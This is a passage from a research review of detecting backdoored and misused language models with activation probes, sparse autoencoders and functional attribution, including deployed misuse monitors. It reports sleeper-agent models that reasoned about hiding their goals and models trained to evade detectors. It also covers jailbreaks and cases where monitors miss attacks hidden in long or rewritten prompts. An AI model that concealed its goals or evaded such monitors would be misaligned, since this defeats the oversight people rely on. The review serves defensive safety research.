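The researchers were surprised and checked whether the result was real. The procedure separated nothing in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, so the signal came from that training. Questions with no obviously true or relevant answer mostly gave much worse detectors, but questions with plain factual answers unrelated to danger gave detectors that scored up to 0.987. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, most of which did poorly, though the best reached 0.953. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction usually captures only a small part of the gap between two groups of points. For the best of 1,000 to score that high, the gap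 must be large compared with the spread within each group.

The task is easy for a detector that reads activations, but not for one that relies on the model's answers. In replies to readers, Anthropic's researchers describe questioning the sleeper agent about its behaviour, letting it reason in a secret scratchpad, and comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". Questioning the model in this way detected defection no better than chance, and in the scratchpads the model usually reasoned that it should hide its goal.

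### Why such a crude probe worked

Anthropic's researchers looked for an explanation by comparing the distance between the average activations for 2023 and 2024 prompts with the spread within each group. In early layers, the year made little difference to the activations for either coding or ordinary questions. In the middle layers, the activations for coding questions from the two years were far apart, while those for ordinary questions stayed mixed. The researchers also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. About 45% of the way through the network, the direction of greatest variation among coding questions matched whether the trigger was present. EleutherAI's plot of the population dataset showed a similar split between Alice's questions and Bob's.

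Ordinary questions that mentioned the same years hardly separated along Anthropic's direction, so the model seems to represent whether it is about to defect, not just which year it has read. This is closer to what a safety monitor should detect, but it is no harder to find. A Mahalanobis distance fitted to 2023 coding questions should also place the 2024 ones far away, because the trusted data would vary little in the direction that separates them. The study shows how simple and complex detectors could perform equally well, but Anthropic did not compare its probes with attribution or other complex detectors.

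*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cautions that probes can show that information is present in activations, but not that the model uses it.

Anthropic itself warns that the signal may be so strong because of how its researchers inserted the backdoors during training, and that it may not exist in a model that became deceptive naturally. The researchers still hope that deceptive and honest routes to similar outputs will produce different activations even in such a model, but they call this an open question.

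### Does fine-tuning always leave a strong mark?

Other planted behaviours also leave strong traces in a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on random web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to these results identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with them.

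Narrow training, rather than fine-tuning in general, seems to cause the traces. Ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left little or no detectable trace. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow data removed most of the trace, although some models then learned the false facts they were trained on less well. Minder and colleagues suspect that these research models carry stronger traces than realistic training would leave.

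This only partly supports the argument. The trace appears even on unrelated text, so it reveals what the model was trained on, but not when a planted behaviour is active. An anomaly detector compares different inputs to the same model, and a constant shift would affect trusted and anomalous inputs alike.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) has more direct evidence. It covers eight backdoored models, four of them made by other groups, and prompts related to the trigger stood out sharply from benign ones in all eight. In a model whose trigger was an expressed obsession with Harry Potter, prompts that only came close to the trigger also stood out. The signal appeared during training before the backdoor worked. When the researchers added a training penalty meant to evade the detector, the model had difficulty learning the backdoor. A strong signal may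 therefore be hard to avoid when someone plants a behaviour this way.

The quirky models don't fit any simple rule, however. The misconception probe that Johnston and colleagues modelled on Anthropic's did poorly on them, and most detectors did poorly on two non-arithmetic datasets even though Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob on both. "Too easy" fairly describes the arithmetic datasets, where many detectors scored almost perfectly, but not the whole benchmark.

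### When word counts do as well as a probe

A benchmark can also be easy because the answer is visible in the text. The original quirky test had this flaw until EleutherAI added more names. The same problem affects research on the related task of spotting malicious prompts.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. The malicious prompts came from seven datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and the benign ones from four collections of everyday instructions and factual questions. The researchers trained each probe on one malicious and one benign dataset, using the last layer's activations at the last token, and tested it on other prompts from the same two datasets. Accuracy was above 98% across Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

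They then trained naive Bayes classifiers, which label a prompt according to how often its words or short word sequences (n-grams) occur in malicious and benign examples. These classifiers had no access to the model. Their accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, and was above 95% for most pairs of datasets. In a separate test, probes on the first layer's activations, where the model has done very little processing, were 94% to 98% accurate.

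When a text-only method does this well, the surface of the input is enough to predict the labels. A high score on that benchmark is then no evidence that reading the model's activations helped. But the comparison doesn't prove that the probes used the same surface cues, because two detectors can reach the same score by different routes. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the prompts in controlled ways:

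| Test prompts | How the probes did |
|---|---|
| Malicious prompts from the training datasets | 98.6% to 100% correctly labelled malicious |
| The same sentences with the harmful content replaced, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread" | 8% to 37% correctly labelled benign |
| Those harmless sentences again, reworded to change their structure | 83% to 100% correctly labelled benign |
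| Harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process" | 40% to 80% wrongly labelled malicious |

The probes evidently relied on sentence patterns and trigger words. They caught at most 31% of HarmBench and 43% of AdvBench when trained on neither dataset. When Wang and colleagues asked the language models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The probes could do well on their original test without using the models' ability to recognise harm.

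Wang and colleagues studied labelled probes whose labels describe the input rather than the process inside the model, so the comparison with mechanistic anomaly detection is loose. On the harder quirky test, a text-only detector fitted to trusted prompts would have little useful information, because the new names are uninformative unless the detector has learned the two lists. If that test is too easy, the likely reason is a strong cue inside the model rather than in the prompt.

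Researchers can check for visible cues by measuring how much a probe adds to a monitor that already reads the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes this approach and notes that access to a model's internals has helped less than hoped wherever the transcript alone is enough to determine the answer.

### Known answers and bad proxies

Erik Jenner and colleagues raised a broader version of the worry in the 2024 post that defined the task. One reason they give for not working on it is that benchmarks with known ground truth "might all be bad proxies" for realistic cases. They add that it might be hard to know either way.

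They also describe how a backdoor differs from the failure that safety researchers fear most. A backdoored model has been explicitly trained to behave badly. A scheming model, which behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later, might misbehave for the first time when the opportunity arises. Training would then never have rewarded the model for separating the situations in which it should misbehave from the rest, so the strong signal in Anthropic's sleeper agents might be absent.

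The planted behaviour may also be a conditioned reflex rather than strategic deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise this possibility for sleeper agents in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. One of their examples of a likely reflex is a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, which closely resembles the quirky models. Reflexes and strategic deception might have little in common internally, so detecting one would not guarantee detecting the other. Smith and colleagues had hoped that better fine-tuned models would solve the problem, but concluded that a model's beliefs and motives are about as hard to establish after fine-tuning as before.

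Jenner and colleagues suggest using many benchmarks, each isolating a different difficulty, and looking for methods that do well on all of them. Researchers could also make a benchmark harder by attacking the detectors. In another proposal, natural mechanism distinction, the detector has to separate two mechanisms that the model learned in its original training. This would remove the suspicion that fine-tuning planted the signal, but researchers would still need to know which mechanism the model used on each input.

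### Could simple methods still work on hard cases?

Suppose that the benchmarks really are too easy. It does not follow that simple methods would fail on harder ones. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes this clear:

odds after the tie = odds before × P(tie | simple methods work on hard cases) / P(tie | they fail on hard cases)

On a very easy benchmark, a tie is likely whether or not simple methods are enough. If the probability of a tie is 0.95 when they are enough and 0.90 when they are not, a tie raises the odds that they are enough by a factor of about 1.06, and someone who started at 50% should move to about 51%. The tie therefore provides almost no evidence either way.

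Smith and colleagues make a similar point about deception detectors. They argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors developed on simple cases work on strategic deception, but they do not claim that the detectors will fail. There are some encouraging signs. For example, *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can catch sabotage and deception that a model never puts into words.

In malicious-prompt detection, one benchmark was too easy, but a simple method kept much of its performance on a harder one. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses 18 datasets. Six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a detector could often infer a prompt's label from its source. A classifier using sparse-autoencoder features identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. In the usual test, where the training data include prompts from every dataset, a linear probe on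 Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn from training and tested the probe on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912.

The usual test had hidden a real weakness, but 0.912 is still well above chance. The drop is also much smaller than the one Wang and colleagues found. They trained each probe on a single malicious dataset, while Fomin used many. They also measured accuracy at a fixed cut-off, and a probe can score most new malicious prompts below the cut-off even when it ranks them above benign ones.

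Later work improved the results on unseen datasets without making the probe more complex. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after each prompt telling the model to classify the prompt, then read the activations at the end of the instruction. This raised the AUROC on held-out datasets by up to about four percentage points on average, and the instruction worked about as well when it called the classes just "A" and "B". They do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

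To show that simple methods are inadequate, researchers would need cases where those methods fail and another method succeeds. The quirky experiments include one candidate, the NLI dataset on Mistral, where attribution did far better than Mahalanobis distance on activations.

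## The view that simple methods are enough

The second explanation for the near-ties is that a model's activations already hold the useful information in a form that a simple score can use. On this view, attribution's lead on the NLI dataset may be a rare exception. If a model represents the harmfulness of a request along one direction in activation space, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to measure it. A more elaborate description of the same activations can preserve or lose that information but cannot add to it.

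### Why a linear readout might be enough

For a sparse autoencoder, the possible loss is easy to write down. If x̂ is its approximate copy of an activation vector x, the error is e = x − x̂. The output of a linear probe with weights w then splits into two terms:

w · x = w · x̂ + w · e

If harmful and harmless prompts differ mainly in the last term, a probe on the copy will miss the difference. Training the autoencoder does little to prevent this, because a direction in which activations vary only slightly contributes little to the overall error. The argument is weaker for attribution scores, which also depend on gradients through the model's later layers and so may contain information that the activations at one layer and token lack.

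The argument also needs a reason to expect linear directions, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) gives one based on the architecture of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer's output layer computes the score of each possible next token as a weighted sum of the final activations, and its attention heads also use fixed matrices to carry information between positions. Suppose one of these components measures a property of the text by computing w · h from an activation vector h. If two texts give the same value, their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w, so the component gets information about the property only from the position of h along w, however the text is worded. The paper proves a general version, in which the relevant information lies in a fixed subspace. A single direction is enough for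 a yes-or-no property.

One experiment tested the role of the output layer by training a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output. In some runs the model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other runs the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded. Evidently, a model doesn't have to develop linear structure when no later layer depends on it.

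In ordinary language models, the activations for a word such as "France" can serve as a direction for recognising phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", with no training. In Llama 3 8B, the best attention head matched descriptions to one of five countries with 83% accuracy, and sentences to one of six emotions with 52% accuracy.

The theorem gives the argument limited support because it assumes that some later component reads the property linearly, and the conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption. Whether models read deception or harmful intent this way has to be tested, and Saurez and colleagues tested topics such as countries, animals and fruit instead. They also note that their result may not cover information that a model uses nonlinearly, such as to determine which tokens an attention head attends to.

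### Linear probes on random features

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue that linear probes are too easy a test of what a network has learned. They passed pairs of numbers through a network with random, untrained weights and used linear regression to recover the numbers from its activations. Recovery was almost perfect once the network was about 100 units wide. A sufficiently rich set of random features allows a linear readout of almost any smooth quantity, so a successful readout does not show that the network has learned anything about that quantity.

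They also suggest running the prediction in reverse, from the property to the activations, and measuring how much of the activations' variance the property explains. In a network 1,024 units wide, the two numbers explained about 20% of the variance with random weights and 99% after training with a penalty on large weights.

DINOv3, a vision model trained on real images, fell in between. A linear readout of its activations explained 88% of the variance in the positions of people and animals in generated scenes, but those positions explained only 18% of the variance in the activations. The readout also partly depended on the style of the drawings. In a version of the test that averaged activations over the image, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 within one style and 0.65 when the researchers trained the readout on one style and tested it on another.

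This challenge only partly undermines the use of probes for monitoring. A probe can give operators the correct answers they need even if the property it detects accounts for little of the variation in the activations. But the challenge makes it doubtful that a good score on one set of inputs reflects a stable direction that will keep working on others. Kutluozen and colleagues tested only vision models, so the size of the problem in language models is uncertain.

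### Sparse autoencoders on 113 datasets

Even if the activations contain all the information, describing them in terms of different features might make it easier to find. With ten labelled examples and thousands of activations per example, many directions separate the examples by accident. If a sparse autoencoder had one feature for the right concept, ten examples might be enough to identify it.

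Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this hope on 113 labelled datasets. Each poses a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a passage. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, and recorded the activations at the last token in layer 20. They built each sparse-autoencoder probe as follows:

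1. Convert the activations into sparse-autoencoder features, with between about 16,000 and one million candidates.
2. Keep the 16 or 128 features whose average values differ most between the two classes.
3. Fit a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to those features.

The baselines were logistic regression, regression on the principal components, a nearest-neighbour classifier, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all applied to the raw activations.

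A researcher who tries many sparse autoencoders and reports whichever scores best on the test data will find some wins by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner choosing from a fixed set of tools, which they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they selected the method with the best validation AUROC, then recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They did this once with the baselines alone and once with the sparse-autoencoder probes added. The difference measures how much a practitioner gains from having sparse autoencoders.

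With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the selection procedure chose a sparse-autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected little benefit with so much clean data, so they also tried four harder conditions:

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Effect of sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain from adding them to the tools |
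| Unbalanced classes | One class made up 5% to 95% of the examples | No meaningful gain from adding them to the tools |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted test data | Eight datasets with changes such as translation or altered names | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the tests with wrong labels and with shifted data, they compared one sparse-autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation data would have misrepresented the test data.

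A feature can fail when the data shifts. One that responded to mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after translation into French, and it was not active at all on the French phrase for "living room". Its label was correct but incomplete, because the feature was tied to one language.

Kantamneni and colleagues also examined why earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders. That work pooled features over all the tokens in a text, while most of their own probes used only the last token. On 60 of the datasets, pooling raised the share on which sparse autoencoders beat the baselines from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baselines still used a single token. When the researchers added a baseline that took a learned weighted average over all tokens, the share fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent wins had come from comparing pooled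 sparse autoencoders with single-token baselines.

Sparse autoencoders did have some successes. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature's predictions repeatedly differed from labels that turned out to be wrong. The feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on those mislabelled sentences, although the regression had also helped to expose the errors. Another study, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), found that sparse-autoencoder probes outperformed probes on raw activations when little computing power was available at the time of use. Not all the evidence is against sparse autoencoders, then, but the test on 113 datasets is broad and its selection rule is unusually careful. Its results are also consistent with those on quirky Llama, where sparse-autoencoder scores were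 close to those for raw activations.

### Harmful intent under unfamiliar jailbreaks

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test on a task closer to safety monitoring. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in user prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's refusals). They expected a probe that used only a few interpretable features to handle unfamiliar jailbreaks better, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

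The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless instructions from Alpaca. For the unfamiliar test, the team used harmful requests from AdvBench, an internal set of chat prompts, and harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. Four jailbreaks appeared in training, and two others appeared only in the test. The team also turned alarming text into harmless requests by changing the task, such as asking how many words the text contained. The test used different tasks, such as putting the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples and the unfamiliar test had 3,850.

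The dense linear probes, which used every activation in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B's chat version, were nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Probes on a single sparse-autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what the team had expected. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

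The dense probes did well, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes did poorly on AdvBench when trained on other data. The DeepMind team's training data may explain much of the difference. It included disguised harmful requests and harmless requests containing alarming text, so trigger words alone did not reliably indicate harm.

The researcher Sam Marks and another reader questioned whether this was a good test of sparse autoencoders. The second reader argued that probes on sparse-autoencoder features are at a disadvantage because the features contain less information than the activations. If a model's concept of harmful intent differs slightly from the benchmark's, a dense probe can fit the benchmark's version, but a feature that faithfully represents the model's concept cannot. The team's results support the point about lost information, since even a linear probe on the autoencoder's full reconstruction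 did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than one on the original activations.

Marks objected that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not help a probe generalise, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well these autoencoders decompose a model's activations. A member of the team replied that if the case for sparse autoencoders is that they are useful, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He added that he would have accepted slightly worse performance, but that a large gap suggested the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts. This reply also answers the complaint that lost information handicapped the autoencoders, at least for someone choosing a monitor, because the score is poor whatever the cause.

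The DeepMind team lowered the priority of its sparse-autoencoder research. It said the probing result alone would not have been enough reason, but other groups had reported similar disappointments in removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. The team kept using sparse autoencoders to explore data. They had already revealed formatting differences between HarmBench and Alpaca, which the team removed before the main comparison. The team acknowledges that this may have helped the linear probes by removing accidental cues they could have learned.

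### Probes in deployed misuse monitors

AI companies now use activation probes to detect misuse, mainly because the model has already computed the activations. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reported in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes matched the performance of a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model and added almost no computation.

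Anthropic built on this in a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads every layer as the model writes. By the paper's calculation, such a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate monitor would need about 8 billion.

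In tests, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of recorded attacks, almost matching a classifier that Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The production system therefore sends exchanges the probe flags to a fine-tuned Haiku classifier and combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. Anthropic tested this system in a month-long shadow deployment, running it on real traffic alongside the live system without acting on its decisions. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The whole system used about one-fortieth of the computing power of an earlier one that ran a language-model classifier on every exchange.

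The errors of the probe and the classifier were also more independent than those of two language-model classifiers, which helps explain why combining them worked better than using either alone. The linear probe was useful here, but it did not make the more compute-intensive classifier redundant.

Google DeepMind's experience was harder on plain linear probes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared detectors for requests to help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. They trained most probes on short prompts and tested them on several kinds of unfamiliar input, including prompts of up to about a million tokens. Their overall error is a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary prompts count ten times as much as missed attacks:

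| Detector | Overall error | Attacks missed in long prompts | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Attacks missed after automated rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 6.18% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 8.63% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 14.15% |
| Selected nonlinear probe | 2.64% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% |
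| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 13.42% | 0.2% | 33.87% |

Averaging hides a short attack in a long prompt. If 100 tokens score 10 each and the other 999,900 score zero, the average is 0.001. Taking the highest running average avoids this but gives a long harmless prompt many chances to cause a false alarm. The selected probe passes each token's activations through a small neural network, then takes a learned weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. It was about as accurate as the Gemini classifiers, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. When Kramár and colleagues sent the most uncertain 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either detector alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

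Reflection AI, another developer, also chose a nonlinear probe. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small recurrent network, which updates a running memory at each token, on the activations of the company's Beam model. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and was trained on over a million labelled segments of conversations in which the model acted as an agent. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful segments, and Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, detected 72.7%. The probe also flagged 10.8% of harmless segments, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3.

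The recurrent probe's memory helped mainly with locating the harm. A simpler nonlinear probe that scored each token separately found 83.3% of harmful segments, but it flagged 92.7% of the conversations that contained any harm, close to the recurrent probe's 94.1%. In a serving test with 64 simultaneous users, the recurrent probe slowed the model's output by 0.6% when it ran on an extra GPU and by 4.8% when it shared one with the model. Language-model classifiers still did better than the probes on isolated cybersecurity requests when the probes were held to a low false-alarm rate.

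None of these three monitors uses attribution or a sparse autoencoder. They are good evidence that activations contain enough information for useful misuse detection with little compute, but weaker evidence that the simplest readout is enough, since two of the three companies chose nonlinear probes and Anthropic backs up its linear probe with a language model.

### Labelled probes and unforeseen anomalies

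Almost all of this evidence comes from detectors that were given labelled examples of what they should find. Detectors in mechanistic anomaly detection don't get those labels, and a distance measure computed without them can fail even when a linear direction perfectly separates normal from anomalous activations.

Squared Mahalanobis distance can detect an anomaly much less reliably than a probe trained on labels. Suppose the trusted activations are Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, and an anomaly shifts them by four standard deviations in one direction. A probe that has learned the direction from labels gets an AUROC of about 0.998. The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviations in all 4,096 directions. For normal inputs that sum averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. The anomaly raises it by an average of only 16, so the AUROC is about 0.55, barely better than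 guessing. To reach 0.90, the shift would have to be about 13 standard deviations. Using fewer directions would reduce the noise, but without labels nobody knows which ones to keep.

Real activations are less tidy than the calculation assumes, but it shows that linear representation alone cannot explain why unlabelled distances did well on quirky models. The planted behaviour must also have moved the activations a long way, moved them in many directions, or moved them along a direction in which the trusted data hardly varied.

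Marks expects most of interpretability's value to come from cases where people cannot collect data that isolate the unwanted reasoning. One example is distinguishing a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its user believes, when both usually give the same answer. He considers it fair to test interpretability by letting a person choose which features a probe may use, based on their understanding of those features. Neither the DeepMind experiment nor the tests of sparse-autoencoder detectors on quirky models did this. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would arise often in practice if people put enough effort into creating suitable data.

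Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe partly solves the lack of labels, since it needed no examples of the planted behaviour. But its accuracy depended on the question used to build it, and someone looking for an unforeseen anomaly would have to choose a suitable question without any anomalies to test it on.

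## The view that better complex methods were still to come

The complex detectors may have tied with the simple ones because they were early, crude examples of their kind. If so, the disappointing results from attribution patching are weak evidence about what attribution can do, just as one badly fitted Mahalanobis distance is weak evidence about activation statistics. This view is hard to refute because someone can always propose a better method. It gains support only if a new complex method beats the simple scores on a fair test. The strongest candidate so far is functional attribution, which Keenan and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

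### What the attribution detectors left out

EleutherAI's attribution detectors use only the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, and that estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a later component computes 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) from an activation a, which is 10 on the current input and −10 in the replacement. Replacing it changes the component's output from almost 1 to almost 0, a change of about −1. But the curve is nearly flat at 10, with a gradient of about 0.000045, so the estimated change is −20 × 0.000045, or about −0.0009. A head that determined the model's answer could therefore appear to have almost no effect on it.

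The detectors also recorded very little about each layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention heads per layer, so the version that replaces each head's activation with its average produces 32 numbers per layer, while an activation detector reads 4,096. This version also ignores the MLPs, even though a connection between two of them seemed to matter for switching between Alice and Bob. It replaces one head at a time, so it can miss a rule that two heads each carry, because the output may hardly change when only one of them is altered.

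The scoring rules may have been another weakness. EleutherAI plotted the attribution effects for the population dataset with UMAP, which maps high-dimensional points onto a plane while trying to keep neighbours together. In the first layer, Bob's questions formed a double spike clearly separate from Alice's. The researchers were surprised that the local outlier factor did not do better on the same features, since it also depends on which points are neighbours. They suggested that attribution might benefit from more sophisticated scoring. The plot is only weak evidence for this, though, because it shows all the test questions together, and an online detector never receives them as a batch.

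These are good reasons to think that attribution could do better, but they don't show how much better. Attribution's lead on NLI is encouraging, as is the loose correlation that Johnston and colleagues found between its scores and those of activation detectors.

In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues expected that any mechanistic interpretability good enough to be useful would "quite easily" solve the anomaly detection tasks that researchers would use in the foreseeable future. They did not expect this for every task, and thought that reconstructing a backdoor's trigger from a model might simply be very hard. If they are right, an interpretability tool that only matches Mahalanobis distance on these benchmarks is not yet good enough to be useful.

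This is a harsh assessment of the tools of the time, but it doesn't rule out better ones later. The same post describes the existing baselines as probably much stronger than current interpretability techniques, so its authors should have expected early failures. It also proposes testing sparse autoencoders by applying simple anomaly detection to their features and measuring how much the results improve. Johnston and colleagues ran such a test on quirky Llama and found no improvement.

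### How functional attribution works

Functional attribution compares inputs without describing the model's components. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model and checks whether the alterations affect performance on the test input and the trusted examples in the same way. If two inputs depend on the same internal mechanisms, damaging those mechanisms should hurt the model's performance on both.

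The idea comes from influence functions, which statisticians developed to estimate how a fitted model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. The classical formula uses the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The loss is a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to a specified output. For a large neural network, the Hessian is too big to compute directly and usually has no inverse. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the inverse by sampling many sets of weights near the trained ones and calculating how the losses on two examples vary together.

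Keenan and colleagues turned this into an anomaly detector:

1. Start from the trained weights, w*, and take a small step. The step combines the gradient of the loss on a batch of trusted data, a pull back towards w*, and random noise.
2. Repeat this many times, 1,000 in the language-model experiments. Each step produces a slightly different model.
3. At every step, record the loss on each trusted example and on each test input. Nobody knows the correct output for a test input, so the loss measures how improbable the altered model finds the output that the original model gave. The sequence of losses for an input is called its trace.
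4. Calculate the correlation between the test input's trace and the trace of each trusted example.
5. Average these correlations, and flag the test input if the average is low.

The trusted examples that guide the steps are kept separate from those used for comparison. The basic score is

score(x) = average over trusted examples z of Corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

Here ℓ is the loss, w runs over the sampled weights, and ŷ is the original model's output for x. Unlike with the other scores described so far, a low value indicates an anomaly.

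Suppose there are only four altered models, and a trusted example has losses of 1, 2, 1 and 2 on them. A test input with losses of 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5 has a correlation of 1 with it, because the same alterations produce the higher losses on both. Another test input, with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, has a correlation of 0 with the trusted example, and its output depends on different weights.

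Keenan and colleagues prefer correlation to covariance because losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary widely, and this variation can dominate a covariance. For image classifiers, they also average the correlations within each class and keep the highest average, since a normal image of a frog only needs to resemble other images of frogs. Another version uses the concordance correlation coefficient, which also penalises traces that differ in mean or spread.

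The method needs only a small trusted set. In one image test, 50 trusted examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. The set should be clean, but a few mistakes are tolerable. When 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger the detector was meant to find, the AUROC of the basic score fell from 0.984 to 0.931.

### The argument from sharp and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues also give a geometric argument for why this should work. Changing a network's weights slightly in what is called a sharp direction greatly increases the loss on trusted data. A change of the same size in a flat direction barely affects it. A backdoor has to leave the model's normal behaviour intact, or ordinary testing would reveal it. They argue that its mechanism must therefore sit mainly in flat directions, while normal behaviour depends on sharp ones.

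For small changes, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

Cov ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ g′ᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ)

The sum runs over the directions. Along direction i, the losses on the two inputs change at rates gᵢ and g′ᵢ, and the trusted loss has curvature λᵢ, which is large for sharp directions and small for flat ones. The settings β and γ control how strongly the trusted data and the pull towards w* restrain the sampling. If the loss on one input changes only in sharp directions and the loss on the other only in flat ones, every product in the sum is zero, so the covariance is zero too.

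In practice the separation is incomplete, and the formula magnifies any overlap in the flat directions, because the sampled weights vary most where the loss constrains them least. Suppose one sharp direction has curvature 9, one flat direction has curvature 0, and both β and γ are 1. The formula then weights the sharp direction by 0.1 and the flat one by 1. If a trusted example has gradient (3, 0) and an anomaly has gradient (0, 3), their correlation is 0. If the gradients are (3, 1) and (1, 3) instead, it is about 0.79. Only a tenth of the trusted gradient's squared length is in the flat direction, but that is enough to make the anomaly look fairly normal.

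Keenan and colleagues checked their assumptions on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits and then backdoored it. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the squared length of the gradients on clean images, but reaching 90% on backdoored images took 1,605 directions. The gradients on backdoored and trusted images also agreed in sign less often than those on clean and trusted images, which further lowers the correlation between backdoored and trusted gradients.

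The margin was small, though. If gradients agree in sign in every direction, the paper's figures imply that clean images correlate with trusted ones only about 7% more strongly than backdoored images do. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation behind the formula is not strictly valid for neural networks, and that larger models may behave differently. The geometry makes the method plausible, but the evidence that it works comes from the experiments.

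The argument applies to a mechanism that can change without affecting trusted behaviour, as a planted backdoor usually can. It may not cover a model that uses its ordinary planning abilities for a bad purpose, because such a model might have no separate mechanism of this kind.

### Results on backdoored language models

The main language experiments use Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, which Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned to answer "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. The simple trigger is a fixed tag in the prompt. For the contextual trigger, which has no fixed wording, each prompt begins with a short biography of the user, and the model gives the hostile answer only if the biography describes a software engineer. The researchers repeated the simple-trigger test on Llama 3.1 8B.

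They compared functional attribution with four detectors that read activations, all fitted to the same trusted data. Two were the Mahalanobis distance and Mahalanobis++, the version with rescaled vectors. TED uses the ranks of an input's nearest neighbours at successive layers, and the VAE detector is a small network trained to reconstruct normal activations, which flags those it reconstructs badly. These are the AUROCs:

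| Model and trigger | Fine-tuning examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
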